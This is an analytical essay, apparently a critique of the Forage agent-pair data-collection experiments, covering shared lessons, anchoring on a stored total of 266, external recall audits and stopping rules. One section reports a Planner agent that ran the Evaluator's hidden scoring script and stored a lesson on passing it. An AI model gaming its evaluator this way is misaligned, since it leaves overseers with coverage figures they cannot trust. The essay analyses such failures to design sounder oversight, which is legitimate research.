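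The savings are the most solid result, because counting rounds and dollars doesn't require estimating the total. But an Evaluator that stops too early also saves money. One run with lessons cost $9.85, while the other five averaged about $4.19. The six Opus runs that produced the lessons cost about $30 in total. Each Sonnet run then saved $4.27, so it would take about seven to recover that cost. For a single collection, it would be cheaper to use Opus, whose first run cost $5.61 without lessons.

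Opus itself gained little from the knowledge base. All six of its runs took four rounds, whether they started with no lessons or with 46.

Each run calculated coverage with its own denominator, so the rise from 93.1% to 98.6% doesn't measure a gain in recall. A Sonnet run without lessons found at least 90.7% of at least 320 cards, which is at least 290 records, while a run with lessons could report 100% with 266. Some of the extra records were surely duplicates, but others may be real cards that the run with lessons merged or missed. V2 doesn't compare the lists. It would take little work to put all 18 datasets under one contract, merge them, and calculate what share of the merged list each run found. That share still wouldn't be recall, since every run could have missed the same card, but all runs would have the same denominator.

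Xie reports that five of the runs with lessons collected between 226 and 301 records each. But every run with lessons had a denominator of at least 266 and coverage of at least 92.5%, so each should have collected at least 246 records. The record counts and the coverage figures must measure different things.

Agents can underestimate or overestimate the total, so a lesson that corrects one model's habit could make another model worse. Without lessons, Sonnet overestimated the total relative to Opus. The lesson from Opus's first run was to investigate and raise the denominator when the Planner finds a surplus of legitimate records. That was good advice for Opus, but Sonnet needed to remove duplicates before raising the denominator.

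On the easier mathematics question, Sonnet scored 100% in all 12 runs, with or without lessons, but the lessons cut the number of Planner failures from eight to one. On the hardest question, one of six runs with lessons produced nothing, compared with two of six without. Among the runs that produced something, average coverage was 89.9% with lessons and 97.5% without. Xie attributes the lower average to simpler attempts that would have failed without lessons, which is plausible, but a difference of one failed run is too small to establish it.

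Studies with outside scoring give better evidence that lessons can transfer. *Memp* (2025) gave a small Qwen model procedures that GPT-4o had learned, and the Qwen model then completed more tasks in fewer steps. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from several models' records reached 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, 13.7 points more than skills from the best single model. This gives some support to an idea Xie hasn't tested, that Sonnet's lessons might help Opus. *Memp* also found that retrieving too many memories can lower performance. V2's index only grows, and the Sonnet runs that started with Opus's lessons wrote 106 more.

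### Three runs that agreed on 266

The last three Sonnet runs with lessons all ended on a denominator of 266. Xie calls this the strongest evidence that lessons improve the Evaluator's judgement as well as the collecting. The Forage project page describes them as "three independent seeded runs", where "seeded" means they started with Opus's lessons.

The runs almost certainly shared lessons, even though they shared no session. The Evaluator in run 006 justified its total by writing that "denominator 266 matches prior-run convergence confirmed in multiple independent knowledge-base entries". No Opus estimate in any round was 266, so those prior runs must have been earlier Sonnet runs in the same series. On the hardest mathematics question, Opus's last run started with 28 lessons, yet Sonnet's third seeded run had more than 45, which is hard to explain unless Sonnet's own lessons were accumulating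 too.

Xie doesn't list what each run could read, but this is the most likely reconstruction:

| Seeded Sonnet run | Lessons available | Final denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | Opus's | 359 |
| 002 and 003 | Opus's, and those of earlier seeded runs | Between 266 and 359 |
| 004 | Opus's, and those of runs 001 to 003 | 266 |
| 005 | Opus's, and those of runs 001 to 004 | 266 |
| 006 | Opus's, and those of runs 001 to 005 | 266 |

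Run 001 is the only run that tests Opus's lessons on their own, and its total of 359 falls within the range for Sonnet without lessons. The denominators differ by up to 93 cards across all six seeded runs, slightly more than the 91 without lessons. Xie's comparison shows a spread of zero because it includes only the last three seeded runs but all six runs without lessons.

The agreement on 266 has two possible explanations. The first is calibration, in which the lessons gave the Evaluators a precise definition of a product, so they counted the same things. The second is anchoring, in which the lessons contained the number 266 and the agents stopped when they reached it.

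Some details favour calibration. The three Planners started from lists of 254, 260 and 267 products and still finished with the same denominator. In one run the Evaluator named the last three missing cards, so it was working from specific products and not only from a number. But in run 005 the denominator stayed at 266 when the Planner had only about 246 cards. The Evaluator could have had a full list of names, or it could have copied the total.

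The Evaluator's own justification is direct evidence of anchoring. A stored lesson from a seeded run also ends with "the 266 convergence point is stable across runs", which gives any Evaluator that reads it a reason to stop at 266. "Multiple" entries may be very weak evidence, because both agents write lessons after every run and two entries can describe the same result.

Xie acknowledges that the data can't rule out anchoring, but prefers calibration because 266 lies within the range that Opus found independently. That overlap doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since Sonnet was reading Opus's lessons and would probably have reached a similar total either way. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) found that stored procedures raised an agent's success rate over repeated attempts from 74.5% to 79.0%, and attributes this to a bias towards paths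 that had worked before. The bias helped because the tasks had a known outcome, but when the total is unknown, it would make a wrong answer as repeatable as a right one.

It is less clear how strongly current models follow a number in their instructions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave models numbers 1.5 times too high or too low before asking them for a quantity. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved very little towards numbers described as random, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B followed them almost completely. This is somewhat reassuring about models newer than the ones Xie used. But GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, and a stored lesson is presented as a recommendation from earlier runs, not as a random number.

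Nobody knows the total number of NVIDIA cards, so an Evaluator has little to check a stored figure against. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) found that models resist anchors when they are confident, whether or not they are right. An Evaluator is therefore most likely to follow the stored figure when it is unsure.

Both explanations probably contributed. The three runs should count as roughly one estimate, and a shared definition wouldn't make that estimate right. One Opus run collected 297 cards under its own definition, 31 more than the Sonnet runs' estimate of the total.

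*MemRL* (2026) shows how easily people can mistake a stored answer for a stored skill. A memory that Gemini 3 Pro built on the HLE benchmark raised GPT-5.2's score on the same benchmark from 0.354 to 0.571. The paper attributes the gain to general patterns of problem-solving, but also reports that the agent memorised particular solutions through repeated exposure. Similarly, a Sonnet run that inherits the figure 266 may have learned how to count cards, or only the result of the last count.

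### When a shortcut becomes a lesson

The worst lesson in Xie's records came from the Planner that ran the Evaluator's hidden script: "the evaluation script checks for X, so ensure X is present". Xie reports, without giving figures, that this advice degraded later runs. The Planners in those runs received the shortcut in their instructions, so they didn't have to break any rule to use it, and an audit of the files they opened would have found nothing wrong.

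Xie argues that an append-only store limits such damage, since later runs can add contradicting observations next to the bad lesson. The store does preserve the evidence, so an investigator can see what the lesson contained and which runs read it, and no agent can quietly rewrite the history. But the bad lesson also stays in the index, where every new agent reads it. A contradiction appears only if an agent in a later run notices the problem, and an agent that uses the shortcut gets a high score, so it has little reason to look for problems. It is more likely to write a version 2 that confirms version 1. When Xie found the breach, the remedy was to remove the affected experiments by archiving and excluding them.

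V2 also doesn't check lessons before storing them. The lesson about 266 gives the first round's 256 cards as 97.3% of the final total, but 256 / 266 is 96.2%; 97.3% would be correct for a total of 263. This error is harmless, but V2 would have stored a more serious one too.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents keep everything. Their agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini, stored whole past attempts and used similar ones as examples. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

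| What the agent stored | Questions on hospital records | Planning a car's path | Identifying network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every attempt did worse on all three tasks than agents that stored nothing new, though only slightly worse on network attacks. They copied errors from earlier attempts, then stored their own attempts too. Deleting stored attempts that had led to poor results helped when Xiong and colleagues judged the results against known answers, raising accuracy on hospital records to 42.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

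Forage's lessons are short pieces of advice rather than whole attempts, so the percentages won't carry over. The difficulty remains, because an open-world collection has no known answers to check lessons against. An agent that prunes the knowledge base by its own judgement could delete the only lesson that contradicts a common mistake.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a permanent record that nobody can change and a separate working memory that people or programs can correct. A Forage harness could do this by archiving every lesson but indexing only the approved ones. Lam and colleagues haven't tested their framework in an experiment, and its rule for aging memories would need to change here. Under that rule, a memory loses relevance with the time since an agent last retrieved it, so a false lesson that every run reads would keep its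 relevance. The harness should instead count from the last time somebody checked the lesson.

### What to pass on, and when

Nobody has tested the rules below on a Forage pair, so they are proposals. They start from the kind of lesson, because a blocked website and an earlier total carry very different risks. For the ministry's archive, the harness could sort them like this:

| Lesson from an earlier run | Planner | Evaluator |
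|---|---|---|
| The news page lists only recent years | From the start | From the start |
| The old website holds scans that need text recognition | From the start | From the start |
| A fast way to read the older index | From the start | Never |
| Titles with unusual punctuation fail to match | Never | From the start |
| The archive holds about 1,600 notices | Never | After it has saved its own estimate |
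| The 1,450 titles already collected | After its first round | After it has saved its own estimate |
| Titles from the private sample or the reserve | Never | Never |

The list of titles needs the same care as the total, because an Evaluator can find the total by counting the rows. A lesson about what was missing can also reveal titles from an old private sample, so each run needs a new sample.

Shared lessons about sources make the agents' searches overlap, just as the discovery summary does. The Evaluator should therefore treat the listed websites as places somebody has already looked, and try at least one that isn't on the list.

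The harness has to withhold the old total, because an instruction to ignore it may not work. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without their race and gender. Including that information shifted its answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. The shift grew to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore the information, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without it. Giving the question to a fresh copy without the information avoided the problem, provided that the wording didn't reveal it. These were social judgements by an older model, so they support withholding totals only by analogy.

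Once the Evaluator has saved its estimate, it can open the earlier run's estimate and explain the difference item by item. If the new estimate is 1,250 and the earlier one was 1,600, the difference might be 350 scans on a website the Evaluator hasn't searched. It shouldn't average the two numbers. If nobody can name the items behind the older total, the Evaluator should keep the new estimate until someone can.

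Every lesson should also record the run and model it came from, the agent that wrote it, the contract version, the evidence, the date of the last check, and the lessons that the run had already read. With that record, a reader could have seen at once that run 006's support for 266 came from runs in its own series. If a lesson turns out to come from a breach, the harness can also use the record to find any later lessons that depend on it, then remove them all from the index while keeping them in the archive.

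Some runs should start without any lessons, as controls. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared agents with no memory, a memory they built themselves, another user's frozen memory, and another user's memory that they could update. The frozen memory helped moderately, and updating it brought results close to those of a memory built from scratch. V2 lacks a group with a frozen memory. Six Sonnet runs that read only Opus's lessons, not each other's, would show whether those lessons lead to 266.

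A planted number would test anchoring more directly. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares biased memories with neutral ones as well as with none, so that it can separate the effect of the bias from the effect of having a memory at all. For the graphics cards, one group of runs could read a stored total of 240, another a total of 300, and a third the same lessons with no total. Jhang's index then measures how far the estimates follow the planted numbers:

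index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number).

If the groups' average estimates were 274 and 262, the index would be ln(274 / 262) / ln(300 / 240), or about 0.2, so a fifth of the planted difference would have reached the estimates. An index near 0 would support calibration, and one near 1 would mean that the Evaluators were mostly copying. At about $5 a run, six runs in each of the three groups would cost about $90. The harness should keep those runs' lessons out of the knowledge base, since two of the groups would have learned from a false total.

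## Audit the verdict from outside

Comparing runs with different lessons can show how an Evaluator reaches its total, but only evidence from outside the Evaluator and Planner can show whether that total is right. Suppose the two agents in the smaller archive stop with 240 notices, estimate that 300 exist, and report 80% coverage. They have read each other's results for several rounds, and nothing in the dataset, the metrics or the contract contradicts these figures.

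That agreement can't establish recall, because it would look the same if there were many notices neither agent had seen. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any procedure that selects items from a larger set. For example, auditors who check every collected record and nothing else would see the same evidence whether the 2,000 pages the pair left out held no notices or one notice each. A method that is valid in both cases has to allow for 2,000 missing notices in addition to the 240 collected, which would mean a recall of 11%.

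A Forage Evaluator has more information than these auditors because it also searches outside the dataset. But the same argument applies to the pages that neither agent has opened. Somebody has to open a random sample of them, since another search might have the same gaps.

### Four ways to check

Each audit below starts after the Evaluator has decided to stop, and uses a frozen copy of the dataset and the contract. The working times are rough guesses for the ministry's notices.

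| Audit | What it measures | Work | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample of collected records | Precision | 60 records at two minutes each, or two hours | Anything missing |
| Sample the pages that the pair left out | Missing notices, and therefore recall | 300 pages at one minute each, or five hours | Notices on pages that aren't on the auditor's list |
| Look for known notices that somebody withheld from both agents | Recall | A day or two to assemble 50 notices | Kinds of notice missing from the outside list too |
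| Have a different team or model repeat the search | Recall, and which sources the pair overlooked | A second full run, plus the time to match two lists | Notices that both searches miss |

### Check the collected records

The auditor draws 60 of the 240 records at random, opens each source address, compares the title and date with the original, and searches the dataset for a second copy. If three records fail, about 95% of the dataset, or 228 notices, is valid, though with a sample this small the true share could be from 86% to 99%.

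*ATTRICITE* (2026), a project that trains a small model to recover citations, shows how to draw such a sample. After freezing its data pipeline, the team sampled 100 records from a pool of 6,868, which excluded every record in the training and test sets or used in an earlier audit. The team published the seed that generated the sample, so anyone can draw the same 100 records and confirm that the team didn't replace any. A reviewer applied four checks to each record, and 99 passed. The other failed because text from a figure interrupted the extracted sentence. One failure in 100 is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%.

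Agents' logs can be incomplete, so reading them is no substitute for opening the sources. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three keep a log that can only be added to, but the framework itself writes that log. With SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, the saved records of 19 of 28 runs on one group of models lacked tool calls the model had made. Xie discovered the Planner's use of the hidden measuring script in a log, and gaps like these could have concealed it. A separate program that records network requests and file access would provide better evidence.

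### Sample the pages that the pair left out

For this audit, the auditor needs a list of every page that might hold a notice. Here the list covers the current website, the older index and the merged ministry's old website. A program removes the pages that match a collected record, which leaves 2,000 pages with at most one notice each. The auditor opens a random sample of 300 and finds 24 notices that meet the contract and aren't in the dataset.

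missing notices ≈ 24 / 300 × 2,000 = 160

recall ≈ 240 / (240 + 160) = 60%

The usual 95% range for the share of pages that hold a missing notice is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 300), or 4.9 to 11.1%.

That means 99 to 221 missing notices, and a recall of 52 to 71%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend an exact calculation that accounts for the auditor never drawing the same page twice, which gives a similar range of 51 to 69%. The two agents' figure of 80% is well above both ranges.

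The sample also shows where the missed notices are. Of the 400 notices in this archive, 100 exist only as scans, so about 15 of the 24 missed notices would be scans. An auditor who sees 15 scans from one old website can tell where the Planner should search next without using statistics.

If the 300 pages had contained no missed notices, the rule of three would put their rate at no more than 3 / 300, or 1% of pages, with 95% confidence. At most 20 notices would be missing, and recall would be at least 240 / 260, or 92%. The exact method gives a maximum of 18 missing notices. The rule is more reliable here than it is for a run of search results with nothing new, because the auditor chose the pages at random and fixed their number in advance.

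Proving higher recall takes many more pages. To support a recall of 95%, the auditor would need about 410 pages with no missed notices, and 99% would take about 1,260 of the 2,000. A cleverer audit can't avoid this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when nothing is missing, the number of pages an auditor must open grows roughly as

pages left out / missing items to rule out,

even if the auditor can choose each page in response to the last one and check the whole dataset as well.

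The audit's greatest weakness is its list of pages. If the auditor doesn't know about the old website either, the list will have 1,900 pages and include only the 60 missing notices that aren't scans. A sample of 300 pages would contain nine or ten of them, which suggests about 60 missing notices and a recall of 80%, so the audit would confirm the pair's mistake. The auditor should therefore build the list without the Evaluator's discovery summary, starting from something like the government's own record of which ministries merged and when.

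Mistakes in reading the pages also affect the estimate. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* warns that people who screen records make errors through fatigue. If the auditor overlooked one missed notice in five, the true count would be 30 instead of 24, the total number missing would rise to 200, and recall would fall to 55%. The auditor can also wrongly count a notice as missed if the pair collected it from another address and the program failed to match it. Before counting the 24, the auditor should search the dataset for each one by title and reference number.

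### What document reviewers have learned

This kind of sampling comes from document review. Lawyers search a company's files for relevant documents, and researchers writing systematic reviews search for relevant studies on a question. Software puts the most promising documents first, and the people reading them must decide when to stop.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unread documents that are relevant. In the archive, the estimated elusion is 8%, based on the sample. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among legal reviewers.

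Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. If the pair had left out 100,000 pages and only 1% of them held notices, 1,000 notices would be missing, and the 240 the pair found would be 19% of the total. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) makes this point and proposes a stopping rule that accounts for the number of unread documents. Reviewers set a target, such as 95% recall with 95% confidence. When the software seems to have found nearly everything, they switch to reading the remaining documents in random order. As they read, they keep recalculating the chance of finding so few relevant documents if recall were still below the target, and they stop when that chance falls below 5%.

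For the pair's 240 notices, recall below 95% means at least 13 are missing. A sample of 300 pages would contain none of those 13 about 12% of the time, so finding none in a sample of that size would not be enough to justify stopping.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the rule on data from 21 completed reviews, with 100 runs on each. It missed the 95% target in 3.29% of cases, within the 5% it allows. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row missed the target in 39% of cases. That rule saved more reading on average, 41% compared with 15%, but reviewers could not tell whether they had saved time or lost studies. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues point out in a later commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024), that recall under that rule was as low as 53% at the fifth percentile of runs.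 An agent that stops because its last 50 pages had nothing new uses much the same rule.

Estimating the number of relevant documents from an initial sample, then stopping once that many have been found, doesn't work well either. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated the outcomes for 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, with an initial sample of 1,000. Reviewers aiming for 95% recall would fall short 48% of the time, and 29% of the time they would overestimate the total so much that they would read every document.

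Repeating an audit until it passes is another common mistake. Lewis and colleagues describe legal teams that sample the unread documents, return to work if they find a relevant one, and then sample again. Suppose the archive still holds 20 uncollected notices, and that number never falls. A sample of 300 pages has about a 4% chance of containing none of them, but the chance that at least one of five new samples contains none is 18%. The team should decide in advance how many audits it will allow, and make each one stricter if there will be several. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule also involves repeated testing. They acknowledge that they didn't treat this formally, but in their simulations the rule stopped too early in very close to 5% of trials.

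Some recent work questions whether recall is the right target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop when the documents read so far contain enough information for a decision. On reviews of medical tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusion matched the one drawn from all the evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) bases the stopping point on the expected value of the decision that the documents will inform. These methods would suit someone who wants to know whether the ministry consults the public more than it used to, but they are less useful when the goal is to build the archive itself.

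Readers need to know which stopping rule was used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had let software exclude records and found that 57 didn't state when the software started doing so. Callaghan and colleagues want reviewers to report the recall they aimed for and their confidence in having reached it. The ministry's stop report could add: "Recall among notices on the listed pages is about 60%, and at least 52% with 95% confidence."

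### Look for known notices

The third audit tests the dataset against notices the auditor already knows. For example, a librarian picks 50 notices from the ministry's bound paper volumes and keeps the list on a computer the harness can't reach. When the pair stops, the librarian counts how many of the 50 are in the dataset.

If the known notices are a random sample of the archive, the arithmetic is simple. When the pair has found all r of them, there is 95% confidence that

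recall ≥ 0.05^(1/r).

Finding all 14 items on a list supports a recall of at least 81%, while supporting 95% requires finding all 59 on a list of 59. A larger list can support a similar recall despite some misses. In Lewis and colleagues' calculations, 45 out of 50 supports 80%. A single miss also matters less on a larger list. With only 21 notices, a perfect result supports 87%, but one miss lowers this to 79%, so one error by the librarian could change the verdict.

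In the archive, the pair would have about 30 of the librarian's 50 notices, a recall of 60% (range 45 to 74%). The reserve that the harness set aside earlier gave 80%. That reserve contained no scanned notices because it came from the Evaluator's own search, which couldn't reach the scans. The paper volumes include those notices.

A list from memory would favour important notices, as newspapers do, and so make recall look too high. It is better to pick volumes and page numbers at random and take whatever notice is there.

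Keeping the list secret takes more care than it seems to. *CrossAudit* (2026) planted 43 defects in 30 invented pieces of scientific work to see how many an AI auditor would find. It published a digital fingerprint of the answer key in advance, which can prove that nobody changed the key afterwards but not that nobody read it. An agent from a second company then reviewed the project and found that the key wasn't sealed. The team had set a file rule incorrectly, and anyone could have regenerated the key from the public program that planted the defects. The team accepted the findings and reported the results as exploratory.

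### Have somebody else repeat the search

In *CrossAudit*, the second company's agent reviewed existing work. A stronger audit of a collection has a new team repeat the search. The team gets the user's request and the contract, but not the dataset, the discovery summary or the knowledge base. It should start from sources that the pair didn't use, such as the official gazette or a national library's copies of old websites.

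Suppose this team finds 90 notices and 54 of them are in the pair's dataset. That again suggests a recall of 60%, with a range of 50 to 70%. This estimate uses the same arithmetic as the Evaluator's own two-list estimates, and it also requires the two searches to be independent. The other 36 notices come with source addresses, so the user learns which places the pair never searched.

A second search with a different model would still share the first one's gaps if it opened the same websites. If repeating the full search is impractical, the team can pick three years at random and search those thoroughly. This gives a rougher estimate, but it could reveal a website that the first search missed entirely.

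These audits won't always give the same result. If checking against known notices gives 85% coverage and checking sampled pages gives 60%, the known notices were probably easier to find. The auditor should list what is missing under each method before choosing a figure. Averaging the two would hide the difference between them.

### Audit Forage's own evidence

Forage's strongest evidence is V1's comparison with a known reference, in which the lone agent had a recall of 15.9% and the full system 98.8%. These figures come from the summary of V1 in Xie's V2 report, and the Forage project page repeats them. V2 doesn't give the number of V1 runs, the size of the reference lists or how they were compiled. It also describes the full system's self-assessment as "calibrated" without giving the coverage the system reported. Anyone who wants to check could start with V1's code, which the project page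 links to.

A difference of 83 points is good evidence that the full system can find much more than one particular lone agent, but it doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. The full system added a second agent, separate sessions, gap reports, external anchors and hidden scripts. It may also have had more rounds and a larger budget, since V2 doesn't say whether these were the same for both. An agent that gets a list of missing items and another chance will probably collect more, whether or not it can read its partner's code.

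V1's test of a Planner that wrote its own measuring script doesn't settle this, because the test also stopped the Evaluator from measuring. V2 doesn't report how many items that Planner found.

V2 has no outside reference for graphics cards, but somebody could still audit those results by hand against TechPowerUp, which blocks scripts but probably not human visitors. If Opus's totals are roughly right, about one in 12 of the site's 3,300 entries is a card that belongs in the collection. An auditor who opened 600 random entries would find about 50 such cards and could check each of the 18 datasets for them. A dataset that contained all 50 would have a recall of at least 94%, measured against the cards that TechPowerUp lists. The audit would take a day or two, and none of V2's coverage figures measure this kind of recall.

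### An experiment on isolation

Nobody has switched isolation on and off while keeping everything else in Forage the same. An experiment could do this with three set-ups that use the same model and the same total budget:

| Set-up | Agents | Access to each other's scripts and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | One, with the turns of both | Not applicable |
| Open pair | Evaluator and Planner in separate sessions | Yes |
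| Isolated pair | Evaluator and Planner in separate sessions | No |

Comparing the two pairs would show the effect of hiding the files, and comparing the lone agent with the open pair would show what a second agent adds. All three should use the same contract and start without lessons from earlier runs, and both pairs should exchange the same metrics and gap reports. The open pair's instructions have to mention that each agent may read the other's folder, because otherwise the agents might never look and the two pairs would behave alike. The harness should record when they look.

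The collections need known totals. Researchers could build 20 archives on a private server, each with its own mixture of current pages, forgotten indexes, scans, duplicates and job adverts. They would run every set-up on every archive, so an unusually difficult archive couldn't favour one set-up.

The main results would be recall, precision, and the difference between reported coverage and recall. That difference directly tests for denominator blindness. Even if the isolated pair found no more notices than the open pair, more accurate coverage reports would be a good reason to hide the files.

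The number of runs depends on how much recall varies from one run to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points, each set-up needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)² runs,

where s is the standard deviation of recall between runs. If s is 10 points and d is 5, that is 63 runs for each set-up. At about $5 a run, the two pairs would cost around $630 and the lone agent another $315. With six runs in each group, as in V2, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points. Nobody has published s for Forage, so the researchers should measure it in a pilot. Comparing set-ups on the same archives may also reduce the number of runs they need.

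### Keep some archives for the end

While preparing this experiment, the researchers would adjust the prompts and the harness until the system worked well on the archives they had. They should therefore hold back some archives until all the settings are final. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) shows how much such adjustments can change a result, even when nobody can tamper with the scoring.

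Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asked AI coding agents to find a better way to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The agents could edit one script. A separate program, which they weren't allowed to change, scored each version on forecasts for 2000 to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt. Three independent searches made 661 attempts in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, and scored the chosen methods on it once. The errors in this table are relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

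| Search | Attempts | Error on the search data | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Two of the three methods still beat the simple average on the later forecasts, though by much less, and the third did worse than the average. The third had scored better than the method from search 1 on the search data, so someone who trusted those scores would have chosen the wrong one. The locked program had measured every version correctly, but after about 200 attempts on the same 65 forecasts, the agents had found a method that fitted those forecasts and not the later ones. A Forage harness that locked the measuring script would face the same risk.

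The later data cover only 36 quarters, and neither of the two improvements is statistically significant. Shin treats the result as a guardrail rather than proof. He also notes that a language model may have learned something about the later years from its training, even when the data are not in its workspace.

Testing on graphics cards has the same problem, because a model may have memorized the cards it is supposed to find. Invented archives avoid this problem. If the researchers built 30 archives instead of 20, they could use 10 to develop the prompts and the harness, then run the final comparison once on the 20 that no agent had seen.
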